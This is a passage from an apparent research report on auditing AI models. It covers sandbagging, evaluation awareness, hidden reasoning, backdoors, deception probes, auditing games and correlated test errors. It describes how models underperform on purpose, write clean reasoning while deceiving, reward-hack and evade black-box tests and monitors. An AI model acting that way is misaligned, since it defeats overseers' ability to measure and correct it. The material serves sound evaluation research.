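peralice needed only black-box access, and a prompt can move a model further than steering does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that researchers had built to output a marker when it was being tested. A sentence in the prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker rate close to zero on every dataset. Steering with vectors worked less well, even with the best vector. In that experiment the researchers knew that the behaviour depended on test awareness, because they had put it there. A tester who steers an ordinary model and sees no change may only have used a poor vector, or steered one layer while another still carried the information.

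A change in behaviour is also ambiguous, because a direction may represent more than its name suggests. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised the evaluation awareness of the open model GPT-OSS-20b about as much as features related to scheming did. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, steering the model towards positive emotions increased its destructive actions, and steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. Destructive actions can therefore become more common without any change in how the model represents tests.

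Testers can check for this by steering with directions that should be unrelated to the behaviour. For example, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) steers models on traits such as self-awareness or hallucination at several strengths and records how much more often attacks get past the models' safety training. If ten unrelated directions each raise misuse by about five percentage points, a rise of five points after suppressing test awareness is no evidence that awareness mattered, but a rise of 30 points would be.

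### Fine-tuning to recover a hidden skill

Module D trains the model on hacking tasks with correct solutions, then tests it on different tasks. Each training step changes the weights to make the correct solution more likely. A model that lacks the skill needs a lot of this training to acquire it, while a model that is withholding the skill may only need to learn to stop, which can take very few examples. How much the model improves after a little training therefore helps to show whether it lacked the skill or was withholding it.

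Suppose fine-tuning on 50 examples raises the tested model's hacking score from 20% to 65%. To find out how much of that gain is new learning, the tester fine-tunes a second model on the same examples. This model is of similar size, also scored 20%, and is known not to hide any ability. If it improves to only 28%, the examples probably taught the tested model about eight points of the gain, and it already had the ability behind the other 37. The difference may not matter for the developer's pass rule, because someone who steals the weights can do the same fine-tuning and get the skill whether it was hidden or newly learned.

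Fine-tuning can bring out skills that prompting doesn't, as Hofstätter and colleagues found on their code-writing task. But a model may have the skill and still score low after fine-tuning. The tester may have trained it too briefly. The example solutions may be worse than what the model could have produced, so that it learns to copy mediocre work. This problem is growing for skills in which models outperform the people who write the examples. And if the model shows the skill only when the prompt contains a trigger, training on prompts without the trigger may not change that.

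When no good solutions are available, testers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. This works only if some attempts succeed. A model that deliberately fails all but one in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of producing no successes in 1,000 attempts, which would leave nothing to reinforce.

Fine-tuning changes other behaviour too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* reports that models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic seemed to get better at spotting signs of an evaluation. This is another reason to run module D on a separate copy.

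### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can look for a hidden skill even without correct solutions to train the model on. The tester copies the model, adds a small random number to each weight, and repeats the capability test, then does the same with larger amounts of noise. A model that isn't underperforming should get worse as the noise grows. Tice and colleagues proposed this method because the computation that makes a model underperform may be more fragile than the skill itself. If so, a little noise disrupts that computation first, and the score rises before it falls. They observed such rises in models they had made underperform.

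The model passes if no noisy copy scores clearly higher than the original. Testers need to define "clearly" because they usually try many copies, and the best one can score higher by luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 30%, and testers make 20 copies with noise too weak to affect it. If each copy takes a fresh test of 100 questions, the best score will be about 39% on average. Testers can guard against this by retesting the best copy on new questions and counting only the second score.

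Noise can also raise a model's score on a multiple-choice test without revealing any skill. If a model scores 5% on questions with four options, noise that completely scrambles its answers will raise the score to about 25%, the rate for guessing. But a score of 5% is itself suspicious, since someone guessing on 100 such questions has less than a one in a million chance of getting five or fewer right. A model that consistently scores this low must be recognising right answers in order to avoid them, and a black-box tester can see that without adding noise.

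A model that passes may still be underperforming if the underperformance is as robust to noise as the skill. Noise would then degrade both together, and the scores would fall as they do for an honest model. Fine-tuning pushes the weights in a direction that favours correct answers, while noise moves them at random, so if noise does not recover a skill, that is only weak evidence that fine-tuning would also fail.

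### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought comes between a model's internals and its answers. Apollo Research found in an experiment with o3 that editing the chain of thought changed what the model did. But it is still text the model produces, so training can shape it like any other output.

A written plan to cheat is strong evidence, for the same reason that a harmful answer in module A is, but clean reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model is not cheating. akulakov's *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning* describes a case from that model's system card in which the written reasoning showed no sign of deception, while readings of the activations indicated that the model was reasoning about deceiving and then did it. The readings came from an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of the same model that Anthropic had trained to turn activations into sentences. *White-Box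 Interpretability* notes that some of this tool's output may be made up, and that Anthropic relies on it when a concept appears consistently in the output across many positions in a text. The case is therefore good evidence that clean reasoning can accompany deception, though less certain than a written confession would be.

A developer's training methods affect how strongly innocent-looking reasoning suggests that a model is honest. If honest models write such reasoning 99% of the time and deceptive ones 50% of the time, seeing it roughly halves the odds that the model is deceptive. But if the developer also rewards reasoning for looking innocent, deceptive models may learn to write it 99% of the time too, and then seeing it doesn't change the odds. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought for both Mythos and Opus 4.7,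 and that both system cards flag this as a significant concern.

Even without such training, the reasoning may justify a decision that the model has already made. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) describes a way to investigate this. The method steers a model's internal decision about whether to use a tool, such as a search engine, and a judge then compares the written reasoning with and without steering. The judge sees each pair in both orders, to check that the order doesn't affect its judgment. If steering switches the decision and the reasoning changes to support the new one, a monitor who reads the text is seeing an explanation produced after the decision.

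### What a probe can miss

Module C avoids the problem of polished reasoning because it reads activations directly, but what it detects depends on its training examples. Suppose every deceptive example was a false statement and every honest example a true one. The probe may have learned to detect falsehood instead of deception. If so, it would miss a model that misleads people with carefully chosen facts and raise an alarm when a model writes fiction. Its AUROC on more examples of the same sort could still be close to 1. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that the presence of information in a network doesn't settle what researchers may conclude from it.

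Testing a probe on unfamiliar data exposes some of these false correlates, but only if the data separates the correlate from the concept being tested. If a probe detects false statements instead of lies, examples from another subject won't reveal the problem when every lie in them is also false. Testers would need true statements meant to mislead, and false statements not meant to deceive, such as fiction. They also have to repeat the check when the developer retrains the model, because the same concept may then correspond to different activations.

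A probe that detects nothing is even less informative if the model represents safe and harmful cases alike. Suppose a model mistakenly recommends a dangerous dose of medicine, and its activations are the same as when it recommends a safe one because it represents both as correct. A probe for deception can't separate the two cases, and shouldn't, because the model isn't deceiving anyone, but the dangerous dose still puts the patient at risk. A pass on Module C covers only one cause of harm, so testers need other modules for errors that don't involve deception.

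More often, the model does distinguish the cases but the probe doesn't. A probe of the kind described above takes a weighted sum of activations, and some patterns can't be detected with any weighted sum. Suppose two activations can each be 0 or 1, and they are equal when the model lies and different when it is honest. The lies are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the honest statements are at (0, 1) and (1, 0). No straight line has both lies on one side and both honest statements on the other. A more complicated classifier could separate them, but it could also more easily fit coincidences in its training examples.

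Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limit of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### How many samples a probe needs

Srivastava calculates how much data a tester would need to estimate a model's risk with an imperfect probe. The probe's task is to recognise inputs that contain a trigger. Its sensitivity is the share of those inputs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other inputs that it leaves alone. Its quality is

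γ = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that guesses. To estimate the model's average loss in use to within t, with a chance of at most η of being further off, Srivastava claims that it is enough to have

m ≥ 18 / (γ² × t²) × ln(12/η)

inputs from real use, and the same number from testing. A probe with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a quality of 0.8. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, m is about 15,400. Halving the quality to 0.4 multiplies the requirement by four, to about 61,700.

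This formula doesn't include how rare the trigger is in testing, which makes the result attractive compared with Srivastava's black-box bounds. The first half of the method, which estimates the share of real inputs that contain the trigger, is sound. If the probe flags 90% of inputs with the trigger, 10% of those without it, and 18% of real inputs overall, then the share of real inputs that contain the trigger is (0.18 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 10%.

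The second half estimates how harmful the model is on each kind of input, but Srivastava's correction for the probe's mistakes doesn't always give the right average. Suppose that the trigger is in 10% of real inputs and always causes the greatest possible loss, while other inputs cause none. The true average loss is 0.1, but with the 90% probe, the estimate settles at about 0.012, however much data the tester collects. That is within 0.1 of the truth, but a tester who asked for an error of at most 0.05 wouldn't get it. The formula is best read as a rough indication that poor probes need far more data.

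The method also assumes that the tester has inputs from real use. A tester who can grade the model's outputs on those inputs doesn't need a probe, because the average loss on 185 graded outputs is within 0.1 of the true loss with 95% confidence. A probe is useful when grading is expensive or unreliable, or when it has to monitor millions of conversations that nobody will read.

### Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot find

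Better probes would not remove every limit. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved in 2022 that someone who trains a model for a client can plant a backdoor that the client can't feasibly detect. Anyone with the secret key can then change the model's answer by making small changes to the input. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* that the 2022 work has two main results. The first applies to every kind of model, but only when testers are limited to seeing inputs and outputs. The second holds even against a tester who has all the weights and training data, but it applies only to Random Fourier Features models, which pass their input through a large set of fixed random functions and train only a simple classifier on the results.

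Both results depend on widely accepted but unproven cryptographic assumptions. The white-box result assumes that no efficient method can distinguish one particular kind of constructed data from ordinary random data.

Collins and colleagues built a working version with standard scientific software. Their backdoored model classified 68.8% of ordinary inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The correct key changed the classification of about 87% of inputs, or more than 99% after the researchers adjusted one setting, while a random key did no better than chance. They ran three statistical tests on the model's internal numbers and three on its outputs, and none found a significant difference from a clean model.

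Those six results add little to the proof. The researchers also compared two clean models and again found no difference, which suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms but doesn't establish that they could have detected a backdoor. The models were small, and Collins and colleagues say their results don't show that these sizes are cryptographically secure. They also didn't try an opponent who chooses each query based on earlier answers. They did establish that planting such a backdoor takes ordinary programming skill and no special cryptographic software.

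The white-box proof doesn't cover language models. It depends on a part of the model that is supposed to be random, whereas nearly all of a language model's weights come from training. Its construction also needs inputs that someone can alter by small numerical amounts, which isn't possible with the words of a prompt. The proof therefore doesn't show that probing a language model is futile, but it does show that full access to a model's weights isn't always enough to find what someone has hidden there.

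For the models the proof does cover, the client can do better than inspect the finished weights. It can generate the random part itself, or have the developer take it from a public source of random numbers that neither side controls. The developer then cannot plant this particular backdoor, and the client can confirm that by checking how the model was made.

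## Experiments that ran both kinds of test on the same model

Researchers need models with known faults to find out whether tests on internals catch faults that interface tests miss. They usually make such a model by fine-tuning an ordinary one to behave in some unwanted way and to hide it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists study in place of people. Testers who don't know what the fault is then look for it with different tools.

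### Games between human teams

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was reward hacking, which means earning a high score in ways the scoring's designers didn't intend. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective.

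That result is weak evidence about the value of access. Even if the team that failed had less access than the others, it may have failed because it was less skilled or less lucky. Two teams that each have a 75% chance of success will get different results 37.5% of the time. The game also included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often a team would wrongly flag one as harmful.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the UK AI Security Institute's own game, which included harmless models. One team prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged, scoring at least ten percentage points lower on some capability test without a password in the prompt than with one. The other three didn't sandbag, but two had odd habits meant to attract suspicion. A second team of three or four people had to say which models were sandbagging. They could compare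 each model with a small one they knew was harmless.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. In the second, they had 80 more hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows their estimates of how likely each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Estimate after first phase | Estimate after second phase |
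|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Doesn't sandbag | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Doesn't sandbag | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Doesn't sandbag | 95% | 95% |

To win, the testers had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every harmless one. By that standard they were right about one model out of five in the first phase and two in the second. The rule gave them a reason to exaggerate their confidence, so the figures are more useful for showing which models the testers judged to be sandbagging than for showing how confident they were.

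#### What each kind of method caught

Reading transcripts and trying prompts misled the testers most. They found nothing suspicious in Cedar and recommended it as the only model fit for release. Yew, which they suspected most, was a copy of the harmless comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. Because Yew was larger, they expected it to be more capable and took its ordinary mistakes for deliberate ones.

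Prompts that raised a model's score were no better as evidence. Even irrelevant prompts sometimes raised harmless models' scores, and Cedar's score rose less than some of theirs. This fits Mahran's theory, since Cedar's replies closely resembled those of a weaker model.

Black-box methods did much better in an earlier trial game with cruder models. In 40 working hours, the testers caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the three harmless models. The success of these methods therefore depends heavily on how well a model hides its ability and how odd the harmless models look.

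The deception probes pointed to Cedar when the black-box methods didn't. Its scores were clearly higher than the comparison model's on many tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But the testers didn't trust the probes enough to act on this, and they had some good reasons:

- On Baobab and Oak, the probes reacted to double negatives, which both models overused.
- On Maple, the scores looked high only because the testers had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger set.
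- On Oak, the scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when the password had unlocked its full ability.

To catch the last of these problems, the testers told each model to underperform and checked whether its probe scores rose as its test results fell. Oak's probe scores didn't rise, so the testers ignored them. Without this check, they might have taken low probe scores as evidence that Oak was honest.

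Fine-tuning worked best. The testers trained each model except Yew on a single correct solution to a task and measured how much its score on that task improved. They did not have time to do this for Yew. Cedar's large gains exposed it. The researchers later confirmed that fine-tuning would have raised Oak's score on the hacking tasks by about 35 points, but the testers ran out of time before they could try it on tasks that use tools.

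Oak's gain also overstated its hidden ability, because the password raised its score by only 13 points. Harmless models improved too: Baobab gained ten points on difficult science questions, and the comparison model gained ten on a set of reasoning tasks. Taylor and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it. Removing it is enough for module D, whose pass rule depends only on the final score. But the training examples have to resemble the dangerous task, since training Oak on other tasks left its hacking score almost unchanged.

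After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise to the weights, the method Tice and colleagues had proposed. On average, the best score with noise was about 9% higher than the original when a model was sandbagging and about 4% higher when it wasn't. Results varied so much between tasks that a tester couldn't have relied on the difference.

The two phases don't cleanly compare access levels, because the same people studied the same models in both. By the time the testers could fine-tune the models, they had already spent 160 hours studying them. Only one team did the testing, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model. The opposing team had also trained the models specifically to fool black-box tests. The game therefore shows that a model can defeat a determined black-box investigation, but not that models trained in the ordinary way often do.

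### Automated testers with different tools

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the tester. This let them repeat each investigation 16 times with each set of tools. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country, in copies of one Llama model. For each behaviour they made four versions, using two ways of planting it and two ways of training the model not to confess, for a total of 56 models.

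The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them was right. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

The most successful tools were black-box:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of plain text outside the usual chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.
- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, raised it to 53.2%.
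- Prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it, raised it to 51.6%.

These tools need only text input and output, but a developer can easily leave them out of an ordinary chat interface, so a tester with black-box access may not have them.

#### Why the black-box tools did better

All three results depended on a second AI model that wrote many varied inputs for the agent. When the agent had to write its own, the same three tools gave success rates of 34.5–35.0%, no better than chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues also had to filter the white-box tools' output heavily before the agent could use it. But those tools mostly analysed a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so the comparison partly reflects how many different inputs each tool tried.

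Some of the models were also trained in a way that suited text completion. For each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents that described it and half on example conversations. Text completion did best on the models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs. A model that has learned a description of itself may repeat it when asked to continue a document, but developers' real models may not have learned such a description.

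White-box tools helped on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four points with the stronger training against confession. The agent did worst with steering towards honesty, at 22.3% overall, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent then followed false leads.

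Two behaviours show how much a tool's success depends on what the tester is looking for. One group of models was biased against regulation of AI. In the versions easiest to investigate, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can label), and in 14 with a second model that describes activations in words. Two of the black-box tools each found it in 15.

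Another group of models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour, probably because general prompts didn't mention Anthropic, so the activations contained little about it. With user sampling, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

The agent sometimes failed even when a tool gave it good evidence. In models that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't work out what the models were doing. An investigation can therefore fail because the tester misread the evidence, even though the tool found it.

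AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms well, because every model had a planted behaviour and the agent could make ten guesses. In the sandbagging game, the testers could lose by accusing harmless models, and this was their most common error.

#### When a model doesn't use its secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared tools on a narrower task. They trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny knowing it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another followed instructions written in code, and the third answered as though it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller AI model, told what kind of secret to look for, had to guess the secret from a conversation, with or without help from one of the tools.

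In conversations meant to make the model confess, prefilling led to the right guess more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools also improved on the conversation alone in these two cases, but by less than prefilling did. Almost nothing worked for the secret word, although prefilling did better when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

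According to Cywiński and colleagues, the white-box tools did worse because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, and its activations may then contain no trace of it. The tools helped much more on ordinary questions, which the model needed the secret to answer. An earlier study of secret-word models, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), found such a trace in a model that gave hints about the word "smile" without ever writing it. When researchers converted the model's activations at each layer into predictions of the next word, the probability of "smile" rose to a peak in layers 30 to 37.

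For this reason, a tester who runs module C only on direct questions about deception could miss a secret. It is better to include tasks that the model can't do well without using what it is hiding.

The way researchers train these models can also affect which tool performs best. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the families only on material related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed most of that advantage.

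Damage from training can also limit what black-box tests reveal. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. Because those models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no", one gave no reasons when asked to explain itself. A model that customers use would normally give some explanation, which might expose the rule.

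Wang and colleagues planted biases about a patient's race, sex or age in medical models and had an AI agent investigate 163 of them. With black-box tools alone, the agent did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning. All three white-box tools helped it find the racial bias. But for the age bias, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 5. A tool that helps find one hidden behaviour may therefore be useless or harmful for finding another, even in models that the same people made from the same original.

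### What a model represents and what it answers

The experiments above measured whether testers found a secret. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared models' internals with their answers more directly. He gave 11 models the same 400 prompts, half from tests and half from real use. He asked each model which kind each prompt was, and also tried to predict this from the model's activations, using a probe built from 203 other pairs of prompts.

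| Model and size in billions of weights | Probe's AUROC | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2, 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 27 | 0.59 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 | 0.87 | 51% |
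| Llama 3.2, 3 | 0.69 | 52% |

With 400 prompts, an accuracy between about 45% and 55% is compatible with guessing, and five of the 11 models fell in that range. The smallest Llama model was one of them and had the best probe result, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

Internal signals and stated answers did not consistently change in the same direction as models grew. In the Gemma family, both got worse with size. In the Qwen family, the two models with the best probe results gave the worst answers. Across all 11 models, the rank correlation between the columns is about −0.26, which can't be distinguished from no relationship with so few models. A tester therefore couldn't have used a model's answers to predict how clearly its activations separated tests from real use.

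Manek concludes that models' internal signals are often stronger than what they express. The table doesn't fully establish this, because one column measures accuracy and the other AUROC. Suppose a model gives every test prompt a 60% chance of being a test and every real prompt a 55% chance. It would answer "test" every time, so its accuracy would be 50%. But its probabilities would separate the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so their AUROC would be 1. Manek also reported the probe's best layer for each model, chosen on the same 400 prompts, but tried only one wording of the question put to the models. A fairer comparison would calculate AUROC from the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

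#### Comparing a probe with token probabilities

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared the two kinds of test on lies. They used eight models trained to pursue hidden goals and to deny having them, and asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so no one could tell from the text alone whether it was a lie.

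After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully. They scored its activations with a probe trained on many true and false statements, and calculated a simpler score from the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying the lie. The probe's AUROC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models, but its median across all eight was 0.908, slightly below the simpler score's 0.913. For these models, grey-box access to token probabilities was about as useful as white-box access to activations.

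The probe did worst on a model trained to underperform at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the researchers added an example of the underperformance to the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They suggest that without the example, the model may not have represented itself as having the goal of underperforming, and so may not have represented its denial as a lie.

Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers but behaved normally with users of the free version. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to business customers. It flagged 2% of the same denials to free users. A probe's result can therefore depend on a trigger, as a black-box test's can. If the testers run module C only in a setting where the model behaves normally, they may learn nothing about the setting where it doesn't.

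These results cover only lies that a separate monitor had flagged from the model's written reasoning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues then hid from the probe. The experiment doesn't show how well the probe would do on lies that leave no sign in the reasoning. But it does show that a probe can fail even when the activations hold useful information. Earlier in 2026, Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective on seven of the same models, and Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better with a larger and more varied set of training examples.

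Probes also did well at monitoring agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues told models to carry out a secret task while doing legitimate work, and tried to identify the steps that served the secret task. In one set of scenarios, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor, an AI model that read the agent's actions. The difference was larger when each method could flag only 1% of innocent steps. At that limit, the best probe for one large Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the secret-task steps than a monitor based on the model Kimi K3. However, the monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning, so the result doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can.

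### Reading modules A and C together

Module A tests for harmful answers and Module C for deception, so a model can pass one and fail the other without either result being wrong.

The experiments suggest checking the probe before relying on its result. If it raises an alarm, testers can run it on honest text in the same style, since double negatives alone set off the probes on Baobab and Oak. If it raises no alarm, they can run it on lies they have told the model to tell. If the probe misses those lies, it gives no good reason to trust a pass on C.

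| Result | Explanations that remain | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| A passes, C passes | The model is safe on inputs like these. Or the tests didn't include the situation in which it does harm. Or it hides its behaviour and the probe misses it. | Run the probe on lies that the testers told the model to tell. If it catches them, repeat both modules in new settings, such as long agent tasks. Harm that appears only there points to a trigger. |
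| A passes, C fails | The model behaves well because it recognises the test. Or it deceives people about something that A doesn't cover. Or the probe is reacting to style or to fiction. | Run the probe on honest text in the same style. If the alarm stops, suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat A. More harmful answers than under unrelated steering suggest that the first pass depended on that awareness. If nothing changes, check the flagged statements against the facts. |
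| A fails, C passes | The model does harm openly. Or it deceives people and the probe misses it. Or the grader made a mistake. | Have a second person read the harmful answers. If they are harmful, ask the model whether it gave such answers. If it denies this and the probe stays quiet, the probe may have missed a lie. If it admits it, open harm is more likely. |
| A fails, C fails | The model does harm and deceives people. Or it does harm openly and the probe is reacting to the harmful subject. Or the grader and the probe both misread the same harmless text. | Have a second person read the answers, then run the probe on honest text about the same harmful subjects. If it still raises the alarm, it is probably detecting the subject. If it doesn't, deception is more likely. |

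## How to count tests whose errors are related

If two modules each miss 10% of unsafe models, together they miss only 1% when their errors are unrelated, but 10% when both miss the same models. A second pass therefore adds less evidence of safety the more the modules' errors overlap.

### What a second pass adds

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models are unsafe, and that two modules each pass 10% of the unsafe models and 95% of the safe ones. The first module passes 20 unsafe models and 760 safe ones, so a model that passes it has a 20/780, or 2.6%, chance of being unsafe. If the two modules' errors are unrelated, the second passes two of those 20 unsafe models and 722 of the 760 safe ones. A model that passes both modules then has a 2/724, or about 0.3%, chance of being unsafe.

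Now suppose that ten of the 200 unsafe models recognise every test and behave well in it. This common cause accounts for half of the 20 unsafe models that each module misses. Each module's other ten misses fall at random among the remaining 190 unsafe models, so the number of these that get past both is

190 × (10/190)² ≈ 0.5.

In total, 10.5 of the 200 unsafe models pass both modules. The joint miss rate is 5.3% instead of 1%, and a model that passes both has a 10.5/732.5, or about 1.4%, chance of being unsafe. The table extends the calculation to more modules of the same quality.

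| Modules passed | Chance the model is unsafe, errors unrelated | Chance the model is unsafe, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Two | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Three | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| Four | 0.003% | 1.5% |

With the common cause, a third pass adds nothing to the evidence that a model is safe, and a fourth slightly weakens it. By then, almost all the remaining unsafe models recognise tests and so pass every module, while each module wrongly fails 5% of the safe models.

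A tester can always multiply if the second figure is the right one:

P(both pass | unsafe) = P(first passes | unsafe) × P(second passes | unsafe and first passed).

The last term is the second module's miss rate among the unsafe models that the first module missed. Without the common cause, it is 10%, the same as the second module's ordinary miss rate. With the common cause, it is 10.5/20, or 53%.

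The same rule applies to safe models, but it matters less there. If both modules raised false alarms about exactly the same safe models, 760 safe models would pass both instead of 722, and the chance that a model with two passes is unsafe would still be about 1.4%.

A tester who doesn't know how much the two modules' errors overlap knows only that between 0 and 20 of the 200 unsafe models pass both. The chance that a model with two passes is unsafe could then be anywhere from 0 to 2.7%, so the second pass may have added no evidence of safety.

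When every step of an argument has to be true, related errors reduce confidence in the conclusion less than independent errors do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components. If they are independent, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires 99.3% confidence in each one. If all seven doubts had the same source, confidence in the conclusion would also be 99.3%. A shared weakness is a problem, however, when a developer counts on one module to catch what another misses.

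### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The concern about related errors comes from an attempt to make software more reliable. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling the slats and flaps on its wings.

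In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such failures are independent. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each program because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

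They then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Six programs never failed. Twenty-three, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the other four on more than 99%. Yet some inputs made eight of the 27 fail together. If programs this reliable had failed independently, the chance of seeing even one such input among the million would have been less than one in 10 billion.

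Knight and Leveson rejected the independence of errors at the 99% confidence level for this particular problem, in a conclusion quoted by the engineering writer Ganssle. They had suspected that people tend to make the same mistakes on hard intellectual tasks, for instance in handling values at the edge of a permitted range. When they asked the programmers which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

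Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. The experiment doesn't show that extra versions are useless, and later work by Hatton, cited in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), found that several versions can improve reliability even when they don't fail independently. But Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) studied the faults behind the shared failures and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would not make such faults much rarer.

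### Why separate testers miss the same faults

Programs written without any copying can still fail together just because some inputs are harder than others. If one flight-control program fails on a landing in turbulent wind, that suggests the landing was a hard case, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this idea to methods for finding faults in a single program. Their model gives each method a difficulty function, which states how likely the method is to miss each possible fault. Let a(i) be the chance that method A misses fault i, and b(i) the chance that method B misses it. The model assumes that for any given fault, A's success or failure doesn't affect B's, so the chance that both miss fault i is a(i) × b(i). Averaging over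 faults, with common ones counting for more, gives

P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + cov(a, b).

The first part is the value expected if A and B were independent. The covariance, cov(a, b), is positive if faults that are hard for A to find tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

Suppose a program has two equally common faults, and testing misses the first 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Testing misses 50% on average, so two independent rounds would both miss a fault 25% of the time. The actual figure is (0.1² + 0.9²)/2, or 41%, because a fault that survives the first round is probably the hard one, which the second round is also likely to miss. When the same method is applied twice, the covariance is the variance of its difficulty function, which can't be negative. Assuming the rounds are independent therefore understates how many faults remain,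 unless all faults are equally hard to find, in which case it is accurate.

Now suppose code reading has the opposite strengths, missing the first fault 90% of the time and the second 10%. Together, the two methods miss each fault 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of the time. This is much better than the 25% expected if their errors were independent, even though code reading is no better than testing on average.

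#### Data from railway signalling

To illustrate the model, Littlewood and colleagues used an earlier experiment on railway signalling programs. Half of the 88 students who took part learned to check code and half learned to test programs. After some exclusions, 27 checkers and 36 testers remained. Each person looked for eight known faults in each of two programs.

| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
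|---|---|---|
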